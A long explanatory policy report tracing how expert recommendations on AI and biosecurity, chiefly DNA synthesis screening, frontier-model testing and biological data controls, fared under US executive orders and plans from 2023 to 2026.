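# What became of expert recommendations on AI and biosecurity, 2023–2026

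## What did the expert reports ask governments to do?

Biosecurity means keeping dangerous pathogens and toxins away from people who would use them to cause harm. Between 2023 and 2025, a commission of the US Congress, the US National Academies and several policy institutes examined a newer risk, that artificial intelligence could help someone make a biological weapon. They mostly asked governments for checks on orders for custom-made DNA, tests of AI models, controls on biological data and the software that learns from it, and new offices to coordinate the effort. In January 2025, a new US administration with different views on regulation took office and inherited any work its predecessor had begun.

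### Ordering and screening DNA

A laboratory that needs a particular stretch of DNA can order it instead of copying it from a living organism. A researcher sends the sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, to a synthesis provider, a company that makes DNA or RNA to order and ships it. The official term is "nucleic acid synthesis", since DNA and RNA are both nucleic acids. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, an August 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the price at a few cents per base pair, the basic unit of DNA, and delivery at two to four business days. Some laboratories instead make their own with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer.

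The genome of a virus is also a sequence, so a person who cannot obtain a controlled virus might try to order its DNA. CSIS recounts that in 2017, two Canadian scientists doing vaccine and cancer research rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought from a commercial provider, for about $100,000.

Nucleic acid synthesis screening, or DNA screening, means checking an order and the customer who placed it before filling it. Software compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and the provider checks who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the product. If the order matches a sequence of concern (a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin), or if the customer looks doubtful, staff follow up and may contact the authorities. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set out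 these steps in voluntary guidance in 2010 and advised providers to keep records for at least eight years. In 2023 it widened the guidance, which remained voluntary, to cover RNA and single-stranded DNA, harmful sequences outside the official lists, and the makers of benchtop machines.

This kind of screening can be no better than the list it checks against. CSIS counted 63 regulated agents and toxins on the federal list, or about 150 with the export-controlled items that apply to foreign orders. Software that looks for resemblance can also miss a protein that does the same damage as a known toxin but has a quite different sequence, and AI can now help design such proteins. CSIS describes a December 2024 study in which screening software at major suppliers missed many of these redesigned proteins; after the researchers adjusted the software, detection rose to as much as 97 percent. The reports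 therefore repeatedly ask for screening that checks what a sequence would do as well as what it looks like.

### Language models and design tools

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn mainly from text and answer questions in ordinary language. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and helps specialists predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) gives the examples of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes proteins fold into, and RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins.

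Language models and design tools raise different concerns in the reports. In *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) thought that a language model could introduce a malicious person who knows little biology to dangerous pathogens and to ways of getting equipment or outside help. That person would still need money, materials and hands-on skill that can't be learned from reading. A design tool might instead produce a toxin or pathogen that does not exist in nature and is worse than anything that does, though in 2023 using one took expertise, and turning a digital design into a working organism was harder still. Experts drew a similar distinction at a later meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026),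 where some participants stressed that general-purpose systems give more people access to relevant knowledge, and others that design tools may extend what sophisticated actors can do.

Language models and design tools also differ in who builds them and how they are released, which may matter more for policy. Only a few companies can afford to build the largest language models, and most of them keep the models on their own servers. Academic groups build many of the leading design tools and, as is normal in science, publish them for anyone to download. A promise from a few companies therefore covers most of the largest language models but very few of the leading design tools.

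### Who gave the advice

Carter and colleagues interviewed more than 30 specialists and made six recommendations in October 2023. In August 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed five measures in *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*.

The advisers with the closest ties to lawmakers sat on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, or "the biotechnology commission"), where four of the commissioners were sitting members of Congress. Congress created the commission in its annual defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022, and it is part of the legislative branch (Congressional Research Service, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, 2025). The commission submitted an interim report in December 2023 and issued a paper of policy options on AI and biology in January 2024. The Johns Hopkins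 Center for Health Security (2024) and other biosecurity specialists welcomed both and suggested additions. The commission's final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), came out in April 2025 with 49 recommendations, one of which covers protection against misuse. The report is mostly about industrial competition with China, and its central request is for at least $15 billion over five years to draw private capital into American biotechnology.

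The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025. Unlike the other reports, it was called for by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. CSIS followed in August with three recommendations, a few weeks after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave much of its advice in letters and responses to agencies, including a February 2024 submission to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, on how to carry out Biden's order.

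### Screening

These groups come closest to agreement in asking for stronger DNA screening. No country required screening when Carter and colleagues wrote. Their summary told governments to strengthen screening frameworks, "including by legally requiring screening practices". The full text of that recommendation is looser. It lists regulations, funding requirements, financial support for compliant providers, and help with screening as possible ways forward, so a government could pick the mildest of these and fairly say it had followed the advice.

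They also wanted customer checks to extend beyond DNA sellers to cloud labs (facilities that run experiments for remote clients), contract research companies and universities' shared laboratories, perhaps with a third party vouching for customers. The first of CNAS's five measures likewise covered both cloud labs and synthesis providers.

Staff of the biotechnology commission (NSCEB) examined the existing arrangements in two 2024 papers, which do not necessarily state the commission's official position. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024) identified two differing sets of guidance, one from HHS and one from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. Both were voluntary, and there was no codified mechanism for alerting officials. Two months later, NSCEB's *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) went beyond the screening of sequences and customers and described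 a system that could quickly detect and respond to security concerns and adapt as technology changed. In its final report, the commission noted that the government had taken 13 years to update its screening guidance and that the standards were still voluntary in February 2025, although the industry itself was asking for enforceable ones. The commission recommended a new federal body whose many duties would include enforcing screening.

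CSIS emphasized technology, asking the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and other agencies to plan a standardized system in which an AI model sorts every order by predicted risk. The provider would log low-risk orders and fill them without delay, and would question customers about medium-risk ones. High-risk orders could need credentials or a government authority's approval. If the model confidently predicted pandemic-scale harm, the provider would stop the order and alert the government. But CSIS also said new security measures should be no more burdensome than existing requirements, and ideally less so. That is hard to reconcile with making some orders wait for official approval, unless the automation saves providers more work than the new steps create.

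### Testing AI models

The reports agree that someone should test frontier models for dangerous biological capabilities, but they disagree, or are vague, about who. Carter and colleagues gave the job mainly to developers, who should start before a model is widely available and bring in teams with expertise in AI, biosecurity and microbiology. Governments would help spread the practice through funding, regulation or other incentives. CNAS called for "regular, rigorous assessments" that cover the whole process of making and using a biological weapon, but did not specify in its list of measures who should conduct them.

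It was also unclear what to test for. In April 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) complained that AI companies and many governments kept stressing the danger, yet no government had issued guidance on which risks threatened national security and most deserved evaluation. The center proposed a short list of harms that governance should cover at a minimum. The list includes AI that would make it substantially easier to create new pathogen variants, or wholly new biological constructs, that could start a pandemic in people or its equivalent in animals or plants. It is deliberately narrow so that the great majority of biological research is left alone.

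CSIS made the most specific recommendations about institutions. It asked Congress to fund NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It wanted CAISI to test biological design tools as well as language models, with help from an interagency task force and similar institutes abroad. Only the most powerful tools would need testing, including those from universities and nonprofits, with the cut-off set by proxies such as the computing power and amount of data used in training. CSIS saw an obstacle because CAISI had recently narrowed its focus to "commercial" AI systems, and it was unclear to outsiders whether that word covered a free tool from a research institute.

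### Controls on data and design tools

Expert advice differed on whether to restrict biological data and design tools. Carter and colleagues recommended research into the question rather than restrictions. They wrote that taking published pathogen genomes off the internet might be impossible, and might do more harm than good by hampering disease surveillance and ordinary science. They thought it more practical to manage access to databases already in private hands. On design tools, they left the basic questions open, including whether to limit access at all and how to identify legitimate users.

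Others went further. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, published a month after the NTI report, singles out seven promising measures, including structured access (letting people use a tool without giving them the tool itself) and identity checks on users. By August 2024, biosecurity experts were asking governments for guardrails on advanced AI models applied to biology, according to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024). That month CNAS suggested that in the long term the United States should "consider a licensing regime for a narrow set of biological design tools", but only if catastrophic capabilities began to appear. NTI also moved beyond its open questions in *Risky Business*, which mentions screening users' requests and allowing only legitimate users access as guardrails that guidance could cover.

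How urgent these recommendations seem depends on what the tools can do. CSIS reports that the National Academies judged in March 2025 that existing design tools could handle simple structures such as molecules but could not design a self-replicating pathogen. By that assessment, CNAS's condition for licensing had not yet been met. CSIS agreed with the finding but thought it too reassuring about the next few years, so it preferred to start testing immediately.

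Withholding data also has a practical weakness, because once a model is public, other people can train it on what was left out. The developers of Evo, a large model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. CSIS notes that within weeks of the model's release, other scientists had trained it further on a benign family of viruses that infect humans.

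The biotechnology commission (NSCEB), by contrast, treated biological data as a strategic resource of which American researchers had too little. It asked Congress to authorize the Department of Energy to build a "Web of Biological Data", a single point of entry to high-quality datasets, and NIST to set standards that would make such data ready for AI. Its only request to restrict data was that Congress oversee existing policies, and add authorities where warranted, to keep China from obtaining bulk and sensitive biological data from the United States. Such restrictions would not address dangerous users inside the United States. When officials later speak of controlling biological data, they may mean keeping hazardous data away from AI models or keeping American data away from China, and the reports support these two aims to very different degrees.

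### Coordinating offices

Carter and colleagues wanted an international "AI-Bio Forum" where developers, governments and biosecurity specialists would work out safeguards together. They asked national governments for "a radically new, more agile approach", with faster rule-making and perhaps formal powers for non-governmental bodies. They expected some of these policy experiments to fail and wanted them to have expiry dates.

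The biotechnology commission asked for a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President, led by a director appointed by the president. The director would write a national strategy, assess security implications, report to Congress every year and hold a joint post in the White House budget office, which would provide some leverage over agencies. The office would deal with national security, but its main concerns would be competition and regulation.

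The other proposal bears most directly on weapons. NSCEB's formal recommendation was only that Congress tell the executive branch to promote "safe, secure, and responsible" work in biotechnology, but the accompanying explanation describes a new entity, preferably in the Commerce Department. It would look for emerging risks, fund safety research, spread good practice, work with other countries and take over biosecurity policies now scattered among agencies. NSCEB wanted it to start "immediately" on modernizing the program that regulates dangerous pathogens and enforcing DNA screening. The commission found that many of the agencies in charge regarded biosecurity as peripheral to their missions, and it rejected the option of letting each continue with its own measures.

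CSIS, writing four months later under the same administration, recommended giving more work to NIST, CAISI and OSTP rather than creating a new office, and asked Congress to fund it. A consolidated body would end the duplication the commission described, but it needs a law, a budget and the consent of departments that would lose responsibilities to it. Existing agencies can start sooner, though they could lose their funding for this work in the next budget.

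None of these recommendations has a firm deadline, and "immediately" is about as close as any comes to one. The biotechnology commission said the country had to act within three years, and it gave itself 18 months to help turn its proposals into bills, but it set no date for making screening compulsory or opening the new entity. NTI, CNAS and CSIS attached no dates to their requests either. The reports therefore provide no timetable for judging whether the government is late, and the firm deadlines in this field come from presidents and Congress.

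### Instruments

A recommendation has no force until someone with authority acts on it, which in the United States usually happens through one of five instruments.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Federal agencies, and others only through powers the agencies already have | A later president's signature |
| Statute | Anyone the law names, private companies included | Another act of Congress or a court ruling, though Congress can also starve a law of money |
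| Funding condition | People and institutions that take federal money | A new policy from the White House or the funding agency |
| Agency program | The agency itself; outsiders usually take part by choice | A budget cut, a loss of staff or a change of priorities |
| Voluntary agreement or guidance | Those who choose to follow it | A decision to stop following it |

Governments often combine these measures. A president can order agencies to write a funding condition, which extends the order to university laboratories it would not otherwise reach, but the condition then depends on an order that the next president can revoke. The 2023 AI order was revoked after less than fifteen months.

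A funding condition on DNA purchases tells scientists who hold federal grants to buy only from providers that screen, which gives providers that want those customers a reason to comply. It gives no such reason to a company that sells only to privately funded buyers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, campaigns for a legal mandate. Its paper *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that a mandate would not add a significant new requirement for companies that serve federally funded researchers, because the president's May 2025 order on biological research already obliges them to screen. If that is right, a statute matters mostly for the rest of the market, which is also where a buyer who wanted to avoid questions would go.

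How a recommendation can be carried out depends largely on whom it addresses. The biotechnology commission directed its recommendations to Congress, where legislation is slow to pass but durable. CSIS addressed two of its three recommendations to OSTP and CAISI, which could act without waiting for a vote. NTI placed much of the responsibility on AI developers, whose compliance, without regulation, depends on their continued willingness.

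### Six possible outcomes

What has happened to a recommendation by a given date falls under one of six headings.

- **Carried out.** A measure is in force that does what the recommendation asked, for the people it was supposed to reach.
- **Carried out in part.** A measure is in force but covers fewer people or activities, or imposes a weaker duty. A funding condition is a partial answer to a request for a legal mandate on all providers.
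- **Replaced by another measure.** The government has chosen a different means to the same end, either from the start or after withdrawing an earlier measure.
- **Stalled.** Somebody with authority has taken a formal step, such as introducing a bill or ordering an agency to write a rule, but nothing is in force and the process has stopped or overrun its deadline.
- **Reversed.** A measure was in force, or an agency had begun to carry it out, and the government ended it without a substitute.
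- **Never taken up.** No formal step followed.

These categories can overlap. A policy that an administration withdraws and promises to rewrite counts as reversed on the day of withdrawal, stalled if the rewrite is late, and replaced once the rewrite appears. Broadly worded recommendations are harder to classify. Almost any biosecurity initiative would satisfy the commission's formal recommendation on "safe, secure, and responsible" research, but the text beneath it calls for a new body with enforcement powers. Where a report gives a more concrete version, that version is the fairer test, because the experts would have noticed if it was not carried out.

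### Match and cause

None of these headings shows whether a report influenced a government, because a government can do exactly what a report advised for unrelated reasons.

In their NTI report, Carter and colleagues listed "funding requirements" among the ways to get DNA providers to screen. The 2023 AI order led to such a requirement in the White House framework of April 2024, which tied federal research money to buying from providers that screen. The published report cannot have caused the order, which the president signed a few days before the report's release, according to Harley (2023) in the news article *Nuclear Threat Initiative says urgent steps needed to manage AI dangers*.

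NTI may still have had some influence. The report's list of participants includes the assistant director for biosecurity at OSTP, which later wrote the 2024 framework. He may have brought ideas from NTI's interviews to the White House, or from the White House to NTI. Both may also have been repeating what the field had been saying for years, as HHS had recommended screening since 2010. The dates and the list of participants aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

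Crediting one report with a policy becomes harder as more people ask for the same thing. In a leaflet promoting a screening bill, ARI (2026) lists support from a letter by five Republican and five Democratic members of Congress, executive orders by both Biden and Trump, the biotechnology commission's final report and the AI Action Plan. That breadth helps campaigners promote the bill, but almost any one of these sources could have been missing without changing the policy. Better evidence of influence would be a bill that copies a report's language, an official who names it as the source, or an unusual detail that appears in one report and then in the rule.

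## What did the 2025 change of administration cancel, keep or replace?

On January 20, 2025, his first day in office, Donald Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed on October 30, 2023. Much of the federal government's work on AI and biological weapons was based on that order. Agencies had already finished some of the work it called for, and much of the rest turned out not to need the order any longer.

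### The biological tasks in the 2023 AI order

Biosecurity takes up more of President Biden's executive order on AI than one might expect. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies biosecurity provisions in the passages on testing, company reporting and federal data, as well as in the part on DNA synthesis. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), assigns most of these tasks to a named official, with a deadline set in days.

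**The screening framework.** OSTP had 180 days to write a framework to encourage synthesis providers to screen. It released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on April 29, 2024, two days late. Agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to require the researchers they funded to buy from compliant providers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* advised researchers to expect the requirement from April 26, 2025. So when Trump took office, the framework was complete, but the funding requirement that would enforce it was not expected for another three months.

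Two follow-up jobs depended on the framework. NIST was to work with industry on technical specifications for screening, and the Department of Homeland Security was to design stress tests of providers' screening systems and report the results every year.

**The Homeland Security report.** The Department of Homeland Security also had 180 days to assess how AI might help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the models involved. Its office for countering weapons of mass destruction finished a 24-page report in late April 2024, and the department published it on June 21, according to the news site MeriTalk. According to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the report found that access to laboratories was still an obstacle for attackers, but that cloud labs could let them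 develop weapons components secretly.

This task was therefore complete about nine months before the revocation. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the homeland security secretary, wrote that the report was meant to guide "potential interagency follow-on policy", but any such policy now depended on the new administration's officials.

Biden's order gave the Defense Department 120 days to hire the National Academies to study how AI could raise or lower biological risks. It also asked for advice on the federal government's own datasets, especially those on pathogens, and on whether training AI on them endangered national security.

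The study was unfinished when the order that commissioned it was revoked in January 2025, and it came out in March. The National Academies say the Defense Department and the Army Research Office supported the work under a contract, and revoking an order does not cancel a contract that an agency signed because of it. The department could presumably have ended the contract separately, but it let the work finish. The published study cites the revoked order when it discusses how to promote and protect innovation.

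The reporting duty was the most intrusive of the biological measures. The Commerce Department was to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report on their most capable models. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include the results of any they had run on whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

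Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biological models are usually much smaller than large language models, so the general threshold would have missed them. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins center, Melissa Hopkins puts the training of Evo 2, which she calls the largest biological model of its time, at 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 22 times the biological threshold and far below the general one.

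Evo 2 appeared in February 2025, a month after the reporting duty ended. It is doubtful whether its developers would have had to report it anyway. The clause on models applied to "companies", while the next clause, on large computing clusters, also named individuals and "other organizations or entities". A university or nonprofit could therefore have argued that the clause on models did not cover it. That reading would have exempted many of the leading design tools.

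Commerce was supposed to impose this duty within 90 days and then keep collecting information, so the work had no natural end, unlike a report. There is no sign that the department had issued a final rule with its own thresholds by January 2025, and the revocation removed the instruction to collect the information.

**The review of federal data.** A council of agencies' chief data officers had 270 days to write guidelines for spotting federal data that could help someone build a weapon. Agencies then had 180 days to review their data and deal with the most serious risks, including those from using it to train AI. If the council had used all its time, the agencies' deadline would have been January 22, 2025, two days after the revocation.

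### What revocation undid

Trump revoked the order in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which rescinded many of Biden's orders and actions, according to a US Code note reproduced by CustomsMobile. He revoked all of it, including the biological tasks and unrelated ones on visas and the labeling of AI-generated images. The administration later justified the revocation in the AI Action Plan by saying that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

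Revoking an executive order ends its remaining deadlines and recurring duties, such as the annual report on screening. But it does not retract published reports or, by itself, withdraw policies that offices have already issued. Agencies also keep the powers Congress gave them and can continue similar work if their new leaders want to.

The screening framework appears to have outlasted the January revocation. In March 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the new administration to "preserve and reaffirm" it, and in a May order Trump told OSTP to "revise or replace" it. Both requests suggest that the framework was still in place. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the end of the screening requirements to the May order.

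Their word for what happened in May, "countermanded", is stronger than the order's own wording, which doesn't suspend the old framework while OSTP writes a new one. In practice the difference may have been small. The Department of Health and Human Services added a notice to ASPR's web page about the rules, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, announcing that agencies would revise or replace them. A university had little reason to build a purchasing system around rules that OSTP was supposed to rewrite within 90 days.

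### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden's 2023 order also asked his advisers to draft a national security memorandum on AI, a directive to the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with security duties. He issued it in October 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25. It dealt mainly with how those agencies should use AI and respond to its use by adversaries, but it was relevant to biosecurity because it included a provision on government evaluation of frontier models. Hopkins compares this provision to a later one in Trump's AI Action Plan.

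Biden's memorandum remained in force for more than sixteen months after the order behind it was revoked. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*).

The replacement has a different emphasis. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as an instruction to adopt AI faster that also revokes certain Biden-era restrictions. Edwards lists four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance comes closest to safety testing, but in her summary it means that the government's own AI systems should be reliable, controllable and protected from interference. That is separate from whether a member of the public could use a commercial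 model to make a pathogen.

Trump dealt with outside models in another order that month, Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order's cybersecurity provisions expand voluntary national security oversight of advanced models but do not require licensing or advance approval. It also notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's 2023 order. The government has regained some of the access it gave up in January 2025, but only where developers agree to provide it.

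### The 2025 biological research order

On May 5, 2025, Trump signed his own order on biological risks, Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It does not mention AI. It mainly concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful or help it spread. Risky research falls under this definition if it could lead to any of seven listed outcomes, including resistance to treatment, a change in the species an agent can infect, and the re-creation of an extinct agent.

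OSTP's immediate tasks were to write guidance for ending federal funding of such research in "countries of concern" such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. It was also to write guidance for suspending federally funded work of this kind until a new policy was ready. In a notice of June 18, the National Institutes of Health gave research institutions until June 30 to review their projects and report any that met the definition (Elliott 2025).

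The new policy was due within 120 days, by early September 2025. It was to replace a 2024 policy on high-risk research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the 2024 policy was scheduled to take effect on May 6, the day after Trump signed his order, and institutions had already prepared for it. The replacement came in July 2026, about ten months late.

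OSTP had 90 days, until early August 2025, to revise or replace the screening framework, but it missed the deadline. On June 24, 2026, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to OSTP's director that more than 400 days had passed and it was still unclear whether a new framework existed. The administration published one on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after the deadline. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article based on reporting by the journal *Science*, the new framework takes effect in stages over 340 days, so the last stage will begin in October 2027.

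The remaining deadline, the most ambitious, gave OSTP 180 days to develop and carry out a strategy for risky research done without federal money, including "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" DNA screening in those settings. If the government lacked the legal authority, OSTP was to help send the president a proposal for legislation. Biden's order had no equivalent. Whatever OSTP prepared, buyers without federal funding are still not covered. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published after the November 2026 policy, describes a workable system for federally funded science and looks to Congress to cover other buyers.

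The order also sets much harsher penalties than its predecessor, which had suggested a provider's attestation as one way to show compliance. Every federal life-science grant or contract must now include a term making compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. The wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue people who obtain its money through false statements. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding immediately and be ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. A grant recipient's violation can also count against their employer.

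These terms apply to screening as well as to gain-of-function work, because OSTP had to build them into the new framework. They give universities a strong reason to take the rules seriously, but during the fifteen months that OSTP was late, there was no updated framework to enforce.

NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed some of the order's actions as protection against misuse but warned that the order also threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics. Ending gain-of-function funding had not been one of the main recommendations in the reports on AI and biosecurity. They had recommended stronger screening, which was a secondary part of the order.

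### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the administration released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan lists "recommended policy actions" for federal agencies, so it carries less authority than an executive order. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan's entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes a short passage headed "Invest in Biosecurity". The passage acknowledges that AI could create new ways for malicious people to make harmful pathogens, and recommends three actions, none of which has a deadline.

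The first is to require every institution that receives federal money for scientific research to use DNA providers and synthesis machines with robust screening and customer checks, and to enforce this rather than rely on "voluntary attestation". This could reach further than the May order. If the condition applies to the whole institution, a university might have to follow it even for DNA bought with private money, though the plan does not specify this.

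The next action is for OSTP to convene government and industry to develop a way for providers to share data about suspicious customers. At present a buyer can split a dangerous sequence into pieces, order each from a different provider and assemble them later, and no provider sees enough of the sequence to notice. Hopkins proposes that an outside body collect reports from all providers and look for matches, without letting them see one another's orders. She expects Congress would have to fund it. In November 2026, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science*, in remarks relayed by 王, that someone could still buy many short fragments from several providers under the new policy.

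The last item is for CAISI to build and maintain AI evaluations related to national security, together with security agencies and research institutions. The same sentence appears in the plan's section on frontier models, where CAISI is also to evaluate those models for biological and other weapons risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", though no developer has to take part.

### How the new measures compare with the advice

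The plan matches expert recommendations most closely on DNA screening. The Johns Hopkins center had asked that the plan keep the 2024 framework, and NTI listed strengthening it as its first request. The administration replaced the framework but kept its central idea, the funding condition. Hopkins traces that condition from Biden's order through the May 2025 order to the plan, and counts its inclusion among the center's main recommendations.

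A funding condition, even one with severe penalties, still fell short of the strongest advice. Carter and colleagues had listed legally required screening among the options, and the biotechnology commission wanted a federal body to enforce it. The penalties made the rule stricter for the people it already covered, but it still left out privately funded buyers. Only the strategy in the May 2025 order came close to covering them.

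On model testing, the plan gave CAISI much the same job that CSIS recommended a few weeks later. But under the plan, companies can decline to share their biological test results, which Biden's order would have required from any company with a model above the threshold. The plan also leaves out the order's lower threshold for biological models, and its passage on evaluation refers to "frontier AI systems", which are mostly language models. Hopkins argued that CAISI should also offer to evaluate the few biological models that pose comparable risks.

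The plan departs most from the more cautious advice in its approach to biological data. It calls for standards for biological data used in AI training and rewards for researchers who publish datasets, and it raises the possibility of a program to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land. This approach resembles the biotechnology commission's view of biological data as a scarce resource. Hopkins supported better data but wanted controlled access to the small share that could raise pandemic risks. It suggested leaving potential pandemic pathogens out of the sequencing program or securing their data.

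CNAS and NTI had wanted cloud labs to check their customers, and Homeland Security had warned in a 2024 report that the labs could help conceal weapons work. The plan recommends investing in automated, cloud-enabled laboratories, but that passage does not call for customer checks.

The May 2025 order and the plan's biosecurity passage both give the work to existing offices, mainly OSTP and CAISI, instead of creating the new biosecurity body that the commission wanted. OSTP missed its deadlines for both the screening framework and the high-risk research policy, though using existing offices could have been faster than setting up a new body.

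| Task | Status in January 2025 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening framework | Complete; funding condition due to start in April 2025 | Replaced by the 2026 screening policy, which takes effect in stages |
| Homeland Security report on AI and weapons | Complete and public since June 2024 | Still available, but the order behind it has gone |
| National Academies study | Under way | Complete; published in March 2025 |
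| Reporting duty for large models, with a lower threshold for biological ones | Ongoing duty until January 20; no sign of a final rule | Reversed; developers may give access voluntarily under a June 2026 order |
| National security memorandum on AI | In force | Replaced in June 2026 |
| 2024 policy on high-risk research | Complete; due to take effect in May 2025 | Replaced in July 2026 |
| Screening for buyers without federal funding | Voluntary | Still no federal requirement, despite the strategy ordered in May 2025 |

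## How did DNA screening become a condition of federal research funding?

Federal policy on DNA screening began in 2010 as advice to the companies that make DNA, and by 2026 it had become a rule for federally funded scientists who buy it. Congress has never passed a general requirement that these companies screen their orders. Successive administrations have instead told the researchers they fund to buy from companies that screen, so a company can choose not to screen if it is willing to lose those customers.

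### Voluntary guidance, 2010 and 2023

Companies were screening DNA orders before the government asked them to. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be misused. Private groups developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s for synthesis companies to use voluntarily, according to Epstein and colleagues. HHS published draft guidance in November 2009, took comments for 60 days and received 22 responses. It released the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, in October 2010.

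The revision, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), followed thirteen years later. As its new title suggests, it added recommendations for users. DNA often passes to someone else after delivery, as when a senior scientist orders a sequence that a colleague uses. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary from the HHS preparedness office that issued the guidance, explains that everyone involved should keep records when a sequence of concern changes hands, and that someone should verify each recipient. Makers of benchtop synthesizers should check their customers and identify sequences of concern before a machine produces them.

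Both versions were voluntary. Most synthesis companies were screening orders by the time of the 2023 AI order, and said they vetted customers, according to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*. But screening costs money, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said in a story carried by KBIA, a public radio station in Missouri, that this cost stays roughly fixed while the price of making a gene keeps falling. Software can handle most orders, but when a sequence is close to a match, a well-paid employee has to work out what it is, who wants it and whether they are allowed to have it.

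A provider that skips screening saves money and never has to turn a customer away. Gronvall proposed requiring all federally funded researchers to buy from companies that follow the guidelines. Screening would then bring in customers instead of putting companies at a disadvantage.

### The 2024 framework

The 2023 AI order was based on the same reasoning. President Biden signed it 17 days after HHS published the revised guidance, and an official FAQ quoted in the same article described the funding condition as "creating powerful incentives" for screening. OSTP announced the resulting framework in April 2024 as a way to encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, though making screening verifiable turned out to be the hardest of the three goals.

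Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) lists six things a provider had to do to keep its federally funded customers:

- declare that it followed the framework
- screen orders for sequences of concern
- check the legitimacy of customers who ordered such sequences
- report suspicious orders
- keep records
- protect its computer systems and information

Makers of benchtop synthesizers had to meet similar requirements. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024) adds that they had to report suspicious attempts to buy the machines themselves.

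Compliance depended on the provider's own declaration, which it could post on a public website or send to the customer and the funding agency. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the provider had to update the statement by January 1 each year and promise to tell those customers and agencies within 72 hours if it stopped complying. The declaration could be very short. In *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, Eurofins Genomics uses a single sentence, in which it "self-attests to complying" for its gene synthesis products and equipment. Eurofins may well screen carefully, but a researcher could not tell from that page.

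Researchers had correspondingly little to do. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025), federally funded buyers could comply by finding the provider's declaration on the provider's website. *Customers* listed the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and the Departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy among the agencies that would impose the rule.

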